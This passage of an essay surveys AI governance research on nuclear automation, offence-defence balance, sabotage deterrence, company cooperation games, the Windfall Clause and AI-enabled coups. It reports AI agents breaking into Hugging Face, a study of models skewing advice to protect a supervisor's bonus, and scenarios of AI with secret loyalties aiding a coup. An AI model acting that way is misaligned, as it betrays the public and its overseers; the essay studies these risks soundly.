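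Keeping a human involved does not guarantee good judgement. In 2003, American operators of the Patriot air-defence system had the final decision on whether to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals and shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues call this *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the 1983 false alarm, resisted it. The system indicated five missiles with the highest confidence, but Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. No one could tell from a promise to keep humans involved whether the operator on duty would question the machine or defer to it.

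*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the arguments for and against automation. Supporters point to faster responses and more accurate early warning. Critics reply that automated systems fail, and that there is very little real data on nuclear war to train them on. States may have another reason to automate. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which studies how advanced AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz on nuclear threats backed by automated systems. These threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. If so, a government could gain from automation that makes its own arsenal more dangerous.

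Insecure states can also build new weapons. In 2015 Russia revealed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to reach the American coast. Geist and Lohn thought Russia probably saw it as a last resort for retaliation, while Western observers saw a doomsday weapon. It would take more than a day and a half to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Russia could not recall it, diplomats would be trying to end a war while a nuclear strike was already on its way.

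Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, has a similar problem. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) finds that its effect on stability is ambiguous. The missile might reassure Russia that it could retaliate. But if Russia launched the missile early in a crisis to keep it safe, other states could wrongly conclude that Russia was preparing to attack.

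These weapons are better evidence that nuclear powers respond to insecurity than that AI causes that insecurity. Russia was also worried about American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, so it would have had reasons to build these weapons without any advance in AI.

### When more investment helps the defender

The essay's cyber example depends on AI helping attackers more than defenders. Six months later, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the *offence-defence balance*, the relative ease of attacking and defending, can switch from favouring one side to favouring the other as both invest more.

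One of their models concerns *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D)/N

With ten flaws, if each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More investment by both sides first helps the attacker, who finds more flaws that the defender has missed, but eventually helps the defender because fewer missed flaws remain.

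Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of an invasion. An attacker can concentrate its army at a few points, while the defender must guard the whole border. In their example, there are ten possible points of attack, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. When both armies have size 1, the attacker can get a force of 0.8 through. At size 2, it can get 1.2 through. By size 5, the defender can guard every point well enough to stop the attack entirely.

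Missiles seem to be different. If each defending missile has a 90% chance of stopping one attacking missile, one in ten gets through. With ten missiles on each side, one gets through on average, and with a hundred on each side, ten do. The defender can't solve this by adding missiles, because they interfere with each other before there are enough to form a complete shield. This model was about defending a warship. If the same reasoning applied to nuclear missiles, larger arsenals on both sides would make retaliation easier, which would support deterrence.

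These models show that "AI favours attackers" is too simple, but they do not show when the balance will change. Both sides' AI tools might also find the same flaws, which would help the defender earlier. Scholars disagree about whether an advantage for attackers makes war more likely, so Garfinkel and Dafoe did not claim that it necessarily does.

Even if it does, the overall harm may not rise steadily. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because keeping the peace takes little military spending. They do worst when the advantage of attacking is intermediate, because they need expensive armies and any war is large. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. In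 a nuclear war, however, even a quick exchange could kill millions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang applied nuclear deterrence to AI itself. They argued that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it might use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project by covertly attacking its training runs or destroying its data centres. If every state expects this response, none should try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attack would lead to devastating retaliation.

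The comparison is weaker than the name suggests. A state that relies on nuclear retaliation can wait until an enemy has attacked, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, based on its best estimate of how close the rival is. This creates the same kind of pressure to act early that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had feared in a nuclear crisis.

The estimate may also be inaccurate. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit. If a state investigates 20 foreign projects, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The state would then have to decide whether to attack a laboratory that was doing nothing unusual.

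*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the plan with an older proposal for an international agreement whose members would destroy a rogue data centre by air strike if necessary. That proposal assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people, and sabotage would require the same. Wildeford is also doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

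Even accurate information might not make sabotage safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising way to avoid a race, but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. Better defences could make matters worse, because if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles.

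Critics and supporters also disagree about who the aggressor would be. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND analysis of the plan, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply in AI Frontiers, counters that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Different governments could describe the same attack in either way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had suggested asking whether a technology makes defensive and offensive actions harder to tell apart, and in this case AI clearly could.

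In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A country can make itself more resilient without knowing exactly what its rival is doing. Mutual restraint is harder, because each side would need much the same information about the other's progress as a saboteur would.

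## The 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies

Like states, companies that want to slow down need some assurance that their rivals will do the same. In July 2019, five months after the *Lawfare* essay, Askell and two colleagues asked what could give AI companies that assurance. All three gave OpenAI email addresses, so they were partly writing about their own employer.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" calls the development of a system responsible if most people would find its risks tolerable, given how bad the harm could be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. Meeting this standard may require more tests, a later release or even giving up the project. Companies can be more or less responsible, but the paper mostly treats responsibility as a yes-or-no choice.

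A responsible company would also look for structural risks. Askell and colleagues list joblessness, "military conflict, and threats to political and social institutions", though not people losing control to AI. A single company can do less about these than about accidents. It can test whether its own software is reliable, but it can't test how many jobs will disappear once every employer uses similar software. The paper's main argument concerns incentives that could make well-meaning companies careless, so it is closer than this list to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure.

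### Why companies may take too little care

In most industries carelessness costs companies money, because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which nobody would pay much for. Askell and colleagues thought all three pressures were weaker for AI.

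Customers can only avoid dangers they know about. Airline passengers cannot judge the software that flies the plane, and buyers of an AI system are in much the same position. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if the first failure is catastrophic. The developer may not know how dangerous its system is either. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety, even one that would gladly spend more if it knew the danger.

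Liability works badly when the harm falls on people who didn't buy the product, or when it is unclear who caused it. A court system might buy a biased program for deciding which defendants to release before trial, and the defendants would suffer from the bias. If AI-generated falsehoods make people trust online sources less, nobody can say how much each company owes. Some disasters would also cost more than any company could pay. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $100 million.

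Regulators need to understand a technology that changes quickly, and they may act too late. If one country is strict, companies can move to another, so governments may compete to be lenient. Bad rules can increase the danger. Askell and colleagues also considered a sudden leap that puts one company years ahead. That company could use its system to undermine competitors or seize resources. It would then depend much less on satisfied customers, and the courts might be too slow to stop it.

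To develop AI carefully, a company has to pay for tests and research, and it may have to make its product worse, for example by limiting the speed of a self-driving car. It may also lose revenue by refusing to build something, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

### How competition adds to the problem

A company certain to finish first would spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. When a company has rivals, time becomes more valuable, and each company may cut its safety work to avoid falling behind, as in the earlier race models. In an extreme case, the companies would cut so much that even winning would be barely worthwhile.

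Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually race each other to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure had raised the minimum level of safety drug companies could get away with. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper doesn't test it. They acknowledge in a footnote that racing to the bottom may be a bad strategy for other reasons, which might also apply to AI.

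### The two-company game

To find out what would make cooperation easier, Askell and colleagues used a game with two companies. A company *cooperates* if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level and *defects* if it does not. Companies that cooperate can still compete on price, quality and everything else. One company's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
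| It cooperates | a | b |
| It defects | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that the other will cooperate. Cooperation pays when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1. The expected value of cooperating is then 4p, and the expected value of defecting is 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Cooperating is better when p is above one half. A company that sees a 60% chance of the other cooperating expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. At 40%, it expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it defects.

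Two companies with these payoffs could end up both cautious or both careless, depending on what each expects the other to do. They get 4 each if both are cautious and 1 each if both are careless, even though the technology and the market are the same in either case.

Now let c = 5, so that a company gains by defecting against a careful rival. Defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always 1 more than cooperating is worth. So a company will defect even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the made-up firms that skipped their tests were in one too. The game with c = 3 is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

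Because of this difference, a credible promise may be enough in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. If a regulator fined every careless company 2, c would fall from 5 to 3 and d from 1 to −1. Cooperating would then always be worth 1 more than defecting. But if the regulator caught only half the offenders, the expected fine would be 1 and the two choices would be worth the same.

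### Five factors that favour cooperation

Each of the paper's five factors corresponds to one term in the inequality. The examples come mostly from OpenAI's summary:

| Factor | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | p rises | Companies reveal how much they spend on safety |
| Shared Upside | a rises | Fraud specialists from different firms meet to exchange methods that help them all |
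| Low Exposure | b rises | The EU bars electronics made with lead solder, so firms that comply lose little there to one that does not |
| Low Advantage | c falls | A manufacturer that ignores the USB standard has a connector that fits few devices |
| Shared Downside | d falls | An accident at one nuclear plant damages public trust in the whole industry |

The names can be misleading. Low exposure means a *higher* b, because the careful company loses less when its rival is careless. One footnote in the paper swaps b and c, but the paper's main list and the inequality match the table.

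In the illustration with c = 3, raising a or lowering c by one point reduces the trust a company needs from one half to one third. Raising b or lowering d by one point has a larger effect, because a company then loses nothing by being the only careful one. Cooperating is then the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will cooperate.

The factors affect one another. If a company stands to gain more from cooperation, its rival has better reason to trust it, and that trust makes the rival more likely to cooperate. Distrust can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore thought some forgiveness was useful, since a company might otherwise retaliate for an honest mistake or a misunderstanding and start a spiral of distrust. They also expected close races to make cooperation harder, because a company just behind the leader has more to gain from a shortcut.

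Real companies interact repeatedly, so they can reward caution and punish carelessness. A single-round game therefore understates how likely they are to cooperate. But if AI improves so fast that one round settles the outcome, companies may have no later chance to retaliate.

The game also assumes that companies choose deliberately and can see what the others have chosen. In practice, a company may neglect safety without realising it, and if an agreement is vague, two honest companies can each believe that the other has broken it. Trust would not help them much without a shared standard.

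Some agreements need less policing than others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers developers who want their AI systems to be able to bargain with each other without disastrous conflict. The hard part is choosing the terms, since each developer may prefer different ones. Once they have agreed, both lose if either departs from the terms. Agreements on safety work need more policing whenever a company can save money or time by quietly doing less than it promised.

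### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues proposed starting by correcting mistaken beliefs. Companies may think they can ignore safety risks, or that their interests conflict more than they do. It also helps if each company knows the others share its worries. For example, the signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement, had publicly committed to avoiding an arms race. But accurate information helps cooperation only if the truth is encouraging. A company that learns its rival is careless will think that rival less likely to cooperate.

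The paper's second proposal was joint research. Companies could share datasets for safety work, develop defences against fake images and audio, or study *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. If shared research makes precautions cheaper, a careful company is at less of a disadvantage against a careless one. Such projects also let companies see what the others are working on. But researchers cannot easily separate results and code from secret product plans, and competition law forbids some agreements between rivals.

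Companies could also open more of their work to outsiders by explaining why they release a system, inviting visitors, or paying people who find flaws. Askell and colleagues suggested that companies open up gradually, so that no company has much to lose if another doesn't do the same. They did not want full openness, since some systems are easy to misuse and some data is private.

Finally, governments, customers and the companies themselves could reward caution and punish carelessness. Askell and colleagues suggested using praise, money and legal penalties, and giving careful developers early access to the newest computing power. They thought well-designed incentives could help with all five factors. Such incentives matter most when c is above a, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because no amount of trust is then enough to make companies cooperate.

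The paper calls all four strategies "robustly desirable", meaning each would help with at least one factor and probably do little harm to the rest. This claim is too strong for openness about capabilities, which makes races more dangerous in some of the models from before and after 2019. It is easier to defend for openness about safety practices.

### When the argument might not apply

The argument assumes that being first gives a company an advantage, but that advantage may be small. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer rules. Some business scholars have argued that latecomers often do better. Askell and colleagues accepted that their assumption might be wrong for AI, and described the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which the first company has at least a moderate advantage.

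The race may also have no final system to build first, so companies could compete indefinitely to stay ahead. The argument still holds if several companies are close together and none is entrenched as the leader. Earlier research suggested that one company tends to end up dominating such races. The further ahead that company gets, the less it gains by trading safety for speed. Its lead might make it more careful, but would also concentrate power.

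Askell and colleagues usually treated companies as if they cared only about profit, although they did not believe it. Employees and investors often care about the people a product affects. These motives mostly favour caution, so leaving them out gives something like a worst case. But the assumption can be self-fulfilling. If executives believe that their rivals care only about profit, they will put p close to zero and may cut their own safety work. The paper leaves open whether AI companies will face a collective action problem and how bad it would be.

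### OpenAI's promises and its rivals

In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The paper gives this promise as an example of a step that could prevent a harmful race. OpenAI has since also described what it might do if a rival is careless.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and chooses safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The version of April 2025 contains a clause about other developers. If one of them develops or releases a system that crosses a danger threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may require less of itself in the same area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three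 conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

The stated purpose of the last condition is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", the danger Askell and colleagues had described.

In the game, the clause raises b, because a company that promises caution can avoid some of the loss if a rival stops cooperating. It may also lower c for the rival, who gains a smaller lead by cutting corners if OpenAI can respond. Both effects favour cooperation, but the clause also gives rivals a reason to doubt that OpenAI's caution will last. If they mistake a change for the start of a race, trust could break down quickly.

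The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because it ties the minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and OpenAI was at 80 when a rival released a system at 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the rival. Only its own judgement of the overall risk would prevent this. Once one dangerous system is available, another adds relatively little risk, but if several companies each reasoned this way, the total added risk could become large.

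Rivals' conduct can affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. When its internal safety group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI announced it. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the whole document requires and which it only allows or encourages. They stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI may still take precautions, but the lack of guarantees makes it harder for a rival to know what OpenAI has promised.

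OpenAI began rewriting the framework in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. This is a rare figure for the burden of a single precaution, which the race models have to assume. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to reach the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks and therefore required stronger safeguards. Competition did not prevent the company from adding burdensome precautions, though nobody knows how many it would have added without rivals.

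### Joint bodies, pledges and auditors

The clause requires OpenAI to find out how well a rival protects its systems, and companies have little reason to trust one another's claims about this. Shared standards and outside inspectors could help. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on the safety of the most advanced models. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was also working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

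The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch an AI safety group by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that they had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The group would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unclear.

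Askell and colleagues had already compared two industries that regulate themselves. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Researchers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One likely reason is its agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. The AI companies modelled their new body on FINRA, which regulates American brokers, but FINRA also answers to a government agency. Without similar government oversight, the new body could raise p by making caution easier to verify, but it might do little to reduce the gains from carelessness.

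Membership is another difficulty. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, 李 adds that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the body could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set the standards. If they are right, a body that made its members more careful could also protect them from competition.

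Governments have collected promises from a wider group. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the commitments as voluntary. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December several developers also accepted ten principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Such pledges help show that the companies share a concern, but signing is easy, so a rival learns little about what the signatory will do under pressure.

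Companies could learn more about their rivals' safety work from audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three proposals in Congress under which a new regulator would evaluate advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. A company that had skipped its safety work might then be unable to release the product it had rushed, which would lower both c and d. Trust would matter less, because caution could be the better choice even for a company that expected its rivals to be careless.

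## Concentrated power and the Windfall Clause

A standards body that shields the largest AI companies from competition would also add to their power. Dafoe had raised the subject of power in the 2018 agenda's chapters on domestic politics and the world economy. There he worried that some people would gain power over others, not that AI would gain power over people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that surveillance, prediction and persuasion can shift power among people even when the technology does what its operators intend.

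### What rulers need other people for

Dafoe listed six things that help determine whether a government is liberal and democratic. One is inequality in control of wealth. The other five are technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action.

People already reveal a lot through their search queries, emails and phone locations, and face recognition and lie detection could reveal more. A state that combined all this information could work out who opposed it and whom they knew. It could then try to persuade some opponents and break up the groups they belonged to.

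In the 2018 podcast by Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens. A dictator with enough autonomous weapons could repress citizens without the army's consent, which Dafoe called "robotic repression".

The need for consent can give a lot of protection against illegal orders. Suppose a ruler needs ten commanders to obey such an order, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only 11%. If ten copies of one AI system replace them, the copies will probably all make the same decision, so the chance is close to 80%. It may be higher if the ruler also chose how to train the system.

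*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, extends the argument to officials and workers. Officials can delay an order, refuse it or tell a journalist about it, and workers can strike. A ruler who could replace both with obedient AI systems would have less to fear from either. A government that gets most of its tax revenue from a few AI companies also has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. Some oil-rich governments are already in a similar position.

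Dafoe thought that the AI of 2018 could already produce extreme surveillance and repression, given more data, sensors and computing power. Replacing most soldiers and officials is much harder, and Forethought's argument depends on AI well beyond the systems of 2025.

### How AI could strengthen democracy

Dafoe also described ways AI could help citizens. A personal AI assistant could make it easier to follow politics and take part. Software could find people who share a neglected opinion and help them organise. An American voter might promise to support a third-party candidate only if 40% of the electorate did the same, which would remove the fear of wasting a vote.

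Even surveillance could have democratic uses, such as holding officials to account. Some forms of encryption let a computer search data for evidence of a crime without anyone reading it, so a society might gain security while giving up less privacy. Trusted lie detectors could make politicians more sincere, although Dafoe noted that they might reward self-delusion instead.

Dafoe expected good personal advisers to arrive late, because they might need abilities close to those of AGI. If so, rulers would get their new tools before citizens got theirs. Capable assistants have since come into wide use, but a few companies run the most popular ones, and an assistant helps its user politically only if the company behind it does not steer the advice. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei warning that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users.

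### Oligopoly and national champions

Dafoe expected AI to favour large companies. An AI service is expensive to develop but cheap to offer to one more customer. Customers also supply data, which improves the service and attracts more customers. He saw Google, Facebook and Amazon as early examples and feared an international oligopoly in which a few firms captured most of the value. As machines replaced labour, more income would go to the owners of capital, who are already richer than most workers.

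Countries without an AI industry might then fear missing out on the most profitable part of the economy. Dafoe thought they could turn to "AI nationalism", in which governments support national champions as they once supported oil companies and aircraft makers. China had already excluded Google and Facebook. If companies could easily move abroad, governments might compete to tax them less, just when they needed money to help people who had lost their jobs. Dafoe asked whether countries could agree on a global tax system to prevent this.

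*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. These figures show concentration in the inputs to AI, but they are weaker evidence of a lasting monopoly in AI services, since rival developers can rent the same computers.

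A lead could also grow by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose a company doubles in size in its first year, triples in its second and quadruples in its third. A rival that follows the same path a year later will be half the leader's size, then a third, then a quarter.

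### How the Windfall Clause would work

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a GovAI report that Dafoe co-wrote, made the most concrete early proposal about concentrated wealth. It proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. *Windfall clause*, an entry on an effective altruism wiki, credits Bostrom with the original idea.

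O'Keefe and colleagues defined a windfall as annual profits, before tax, of at least about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They offered these rates as an illustration:

| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

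The rates work like income-tax brackets, so a company never loses money by earning more. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket or above. The low rate in that bracket is meant to get a company used to paying and to let a court see later that the company intended to be bound.

In one of the report's examples, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

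1. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion.
2. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion.
3. It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the company's profits. The money could support people who lost their jobs to AI, including those in countries with no AI companies to tax. O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would distribute it, but they wanted the distributors to answer to the public, perhaps through elections or outside review, because controlling so much money would make them powerful too.

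### Objections to the clause

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where managers have to act in the company's interests and keep its donations "reasonable". The courts have used the federal limit on tax deductions for gifts as a guide to what is reasonable. That limit is 10% of a company's taxable income, which a windfall payment could easily exceed.

O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost in 2019 would be about $650 million, only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compared the clause to stock options that looked excessive only in hindsight. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg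 options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

This reply gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance in the example were 20%, the promise would cost about $13 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognized this problem and called the project time-sensitive. They also accepted that a company should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises, so the companies most willing to sign may be the least likely to pay.

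O'Keefe and colleagues thought that signing the Windfall Clause could earn a company goodwill, attract employees who value such a commitment, and lower the risk that an angry public would demand heavy taxes or nationalisation. These benefits would begin at once, but the company would pay only much later, if ever.

Investors might still prefer a rival that hadn't signed, which could help a less public-spirited company win the race. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that companies could pay in shares instead of cash. New investors could then buy preferred shares with a stronger claim on the profits. They conceded that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created bad incentives. They were less worried that it would discourage innovation, because it affects only very unlikely profits and leaves the company at least half of each extra dollar.

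A company could also try to avoid paying. The clause could cover subsidiaries, so that moving profits between them would not reduce what the company owed, and if the company sold its AI, the sale price would count as profit. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a company that owed a windfall payment would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might outmatch or corrupt the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, but admitted that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

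O'Keefe and colleagues also supported taxes, which would avoid some of these problems. But they doubted that a government would tax its own AI companies and share the proceeds with the rest of the world.

They acknowledged a more basic limit, which was that the clause would share the profits from advanced AI but leave control of it in private hands. Any shares that the distributors received would probably carry no votes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as a single risk. But the clause could make the distribution fairer without making power less centralized, since a company could give away hundreds of billions of dollars and still decide what the world's most capable AI did.

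### AI-enabled coups

Later research took up the question of control. Forethought described three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, to seize a state:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state insists that military or government AI obey the head of state's orders, and the system has no clear rule for orders that break the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** A system appears to serve an institution but covertly serves someone else. A chief executive could tell a company's AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached military systems.
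- **Exclusive access.** A few people have far better AI than anyone else for hacking, planning or designing weapons, and use it to take over military systems or secretly build their own.

A plotter might not need to control a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because they expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution. Forethought worries that this protection would disappear if AI replaced human soldiers.

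A coup is misuse, but the conditions that make it possible are partly structural. For example, armed forces may automate quickly because they fear falling behind their rivals, even if no one is planning to seize power. Replacing one ambitious leader would then leave the next one with the same opportunity.

The 2018 agenda already contained the main mechanism, a ruler who no longer needs the army. Forethought added a detailed account of how the leaders of an AI company could seize power themselves. Dafoe had considered domestic politics generally less relevant if AGI came within ten years, perhaps because slow social trends would have little time to matter. Forethought, by contrast, argued that very fast progress is itself dangerous, because one project could pull far ahead before anyone could check its power.

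The evidence is still thin. By 2025 researchers had trained AI systems to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The rest of the case relies on scenarios, which can show that a sequence of events is possible but not how likely it is. One from the AI Futures Project assumes that the head of a major AI company is power-hungry, and leaves readers to decide how doubtful that is.

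Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Qureshi presents the view of Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, that courts, legislatures and other checks developed to work at human speed, so a group with a vast and very fast AI workforce might get around them. Elections could continue but matter much less.

### Power inside AI companies

Some company leaders share the concern. In February 2026 Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). *AI Integrity* (2026) describes foreign states as the most likely to tamper with AI systems, but recommends particular scrutiny of executives, who may be tempted to build secret loyalties into these systems after a sudden leap in capability.

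AI models might develop some loyalty without anyone building it in. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. In some trials, the company was about to miss a profit target on which the chief executive's $250,000 bonus depended. In these trials, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when the bonus was safe. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. There was no such effect when the cut could not affect the bonus.

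The gap of 3.8 points is statistically borderline, and only five of the eight models, most of them now old, responded clearly to the chief executive's bonus. A follow-up with four models gave a stronger result, with recommended cuts rising by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. Favouring a boss's bonus is far less serious than helping with a coup, but it suggests that telling a model to be objective may not be enough.

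Anthropic has tried to train its models to refuse such help. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, it compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

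This rule is meant to restore the protection that Dafoe feared autonomous weapons would remove. It depends on the training having worked and on nobody at the company secretly changing it. Forethought therefore recommended giving outside auditors access to the training data and code so that they could check models for secret loyalties. The rule is also hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when each side says the other is acting illegally.

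### Central control and tyranny

Dafoe had feared that a body strong enough to keep AI safe could become totalitarian, and he also wanted safeguards against a tyrannical majority. He thought several cooperating powers might be able to keep AI safe without such a body. Surveillance that could help inspectors enforce an AI agreement could also help a government find its opponents.

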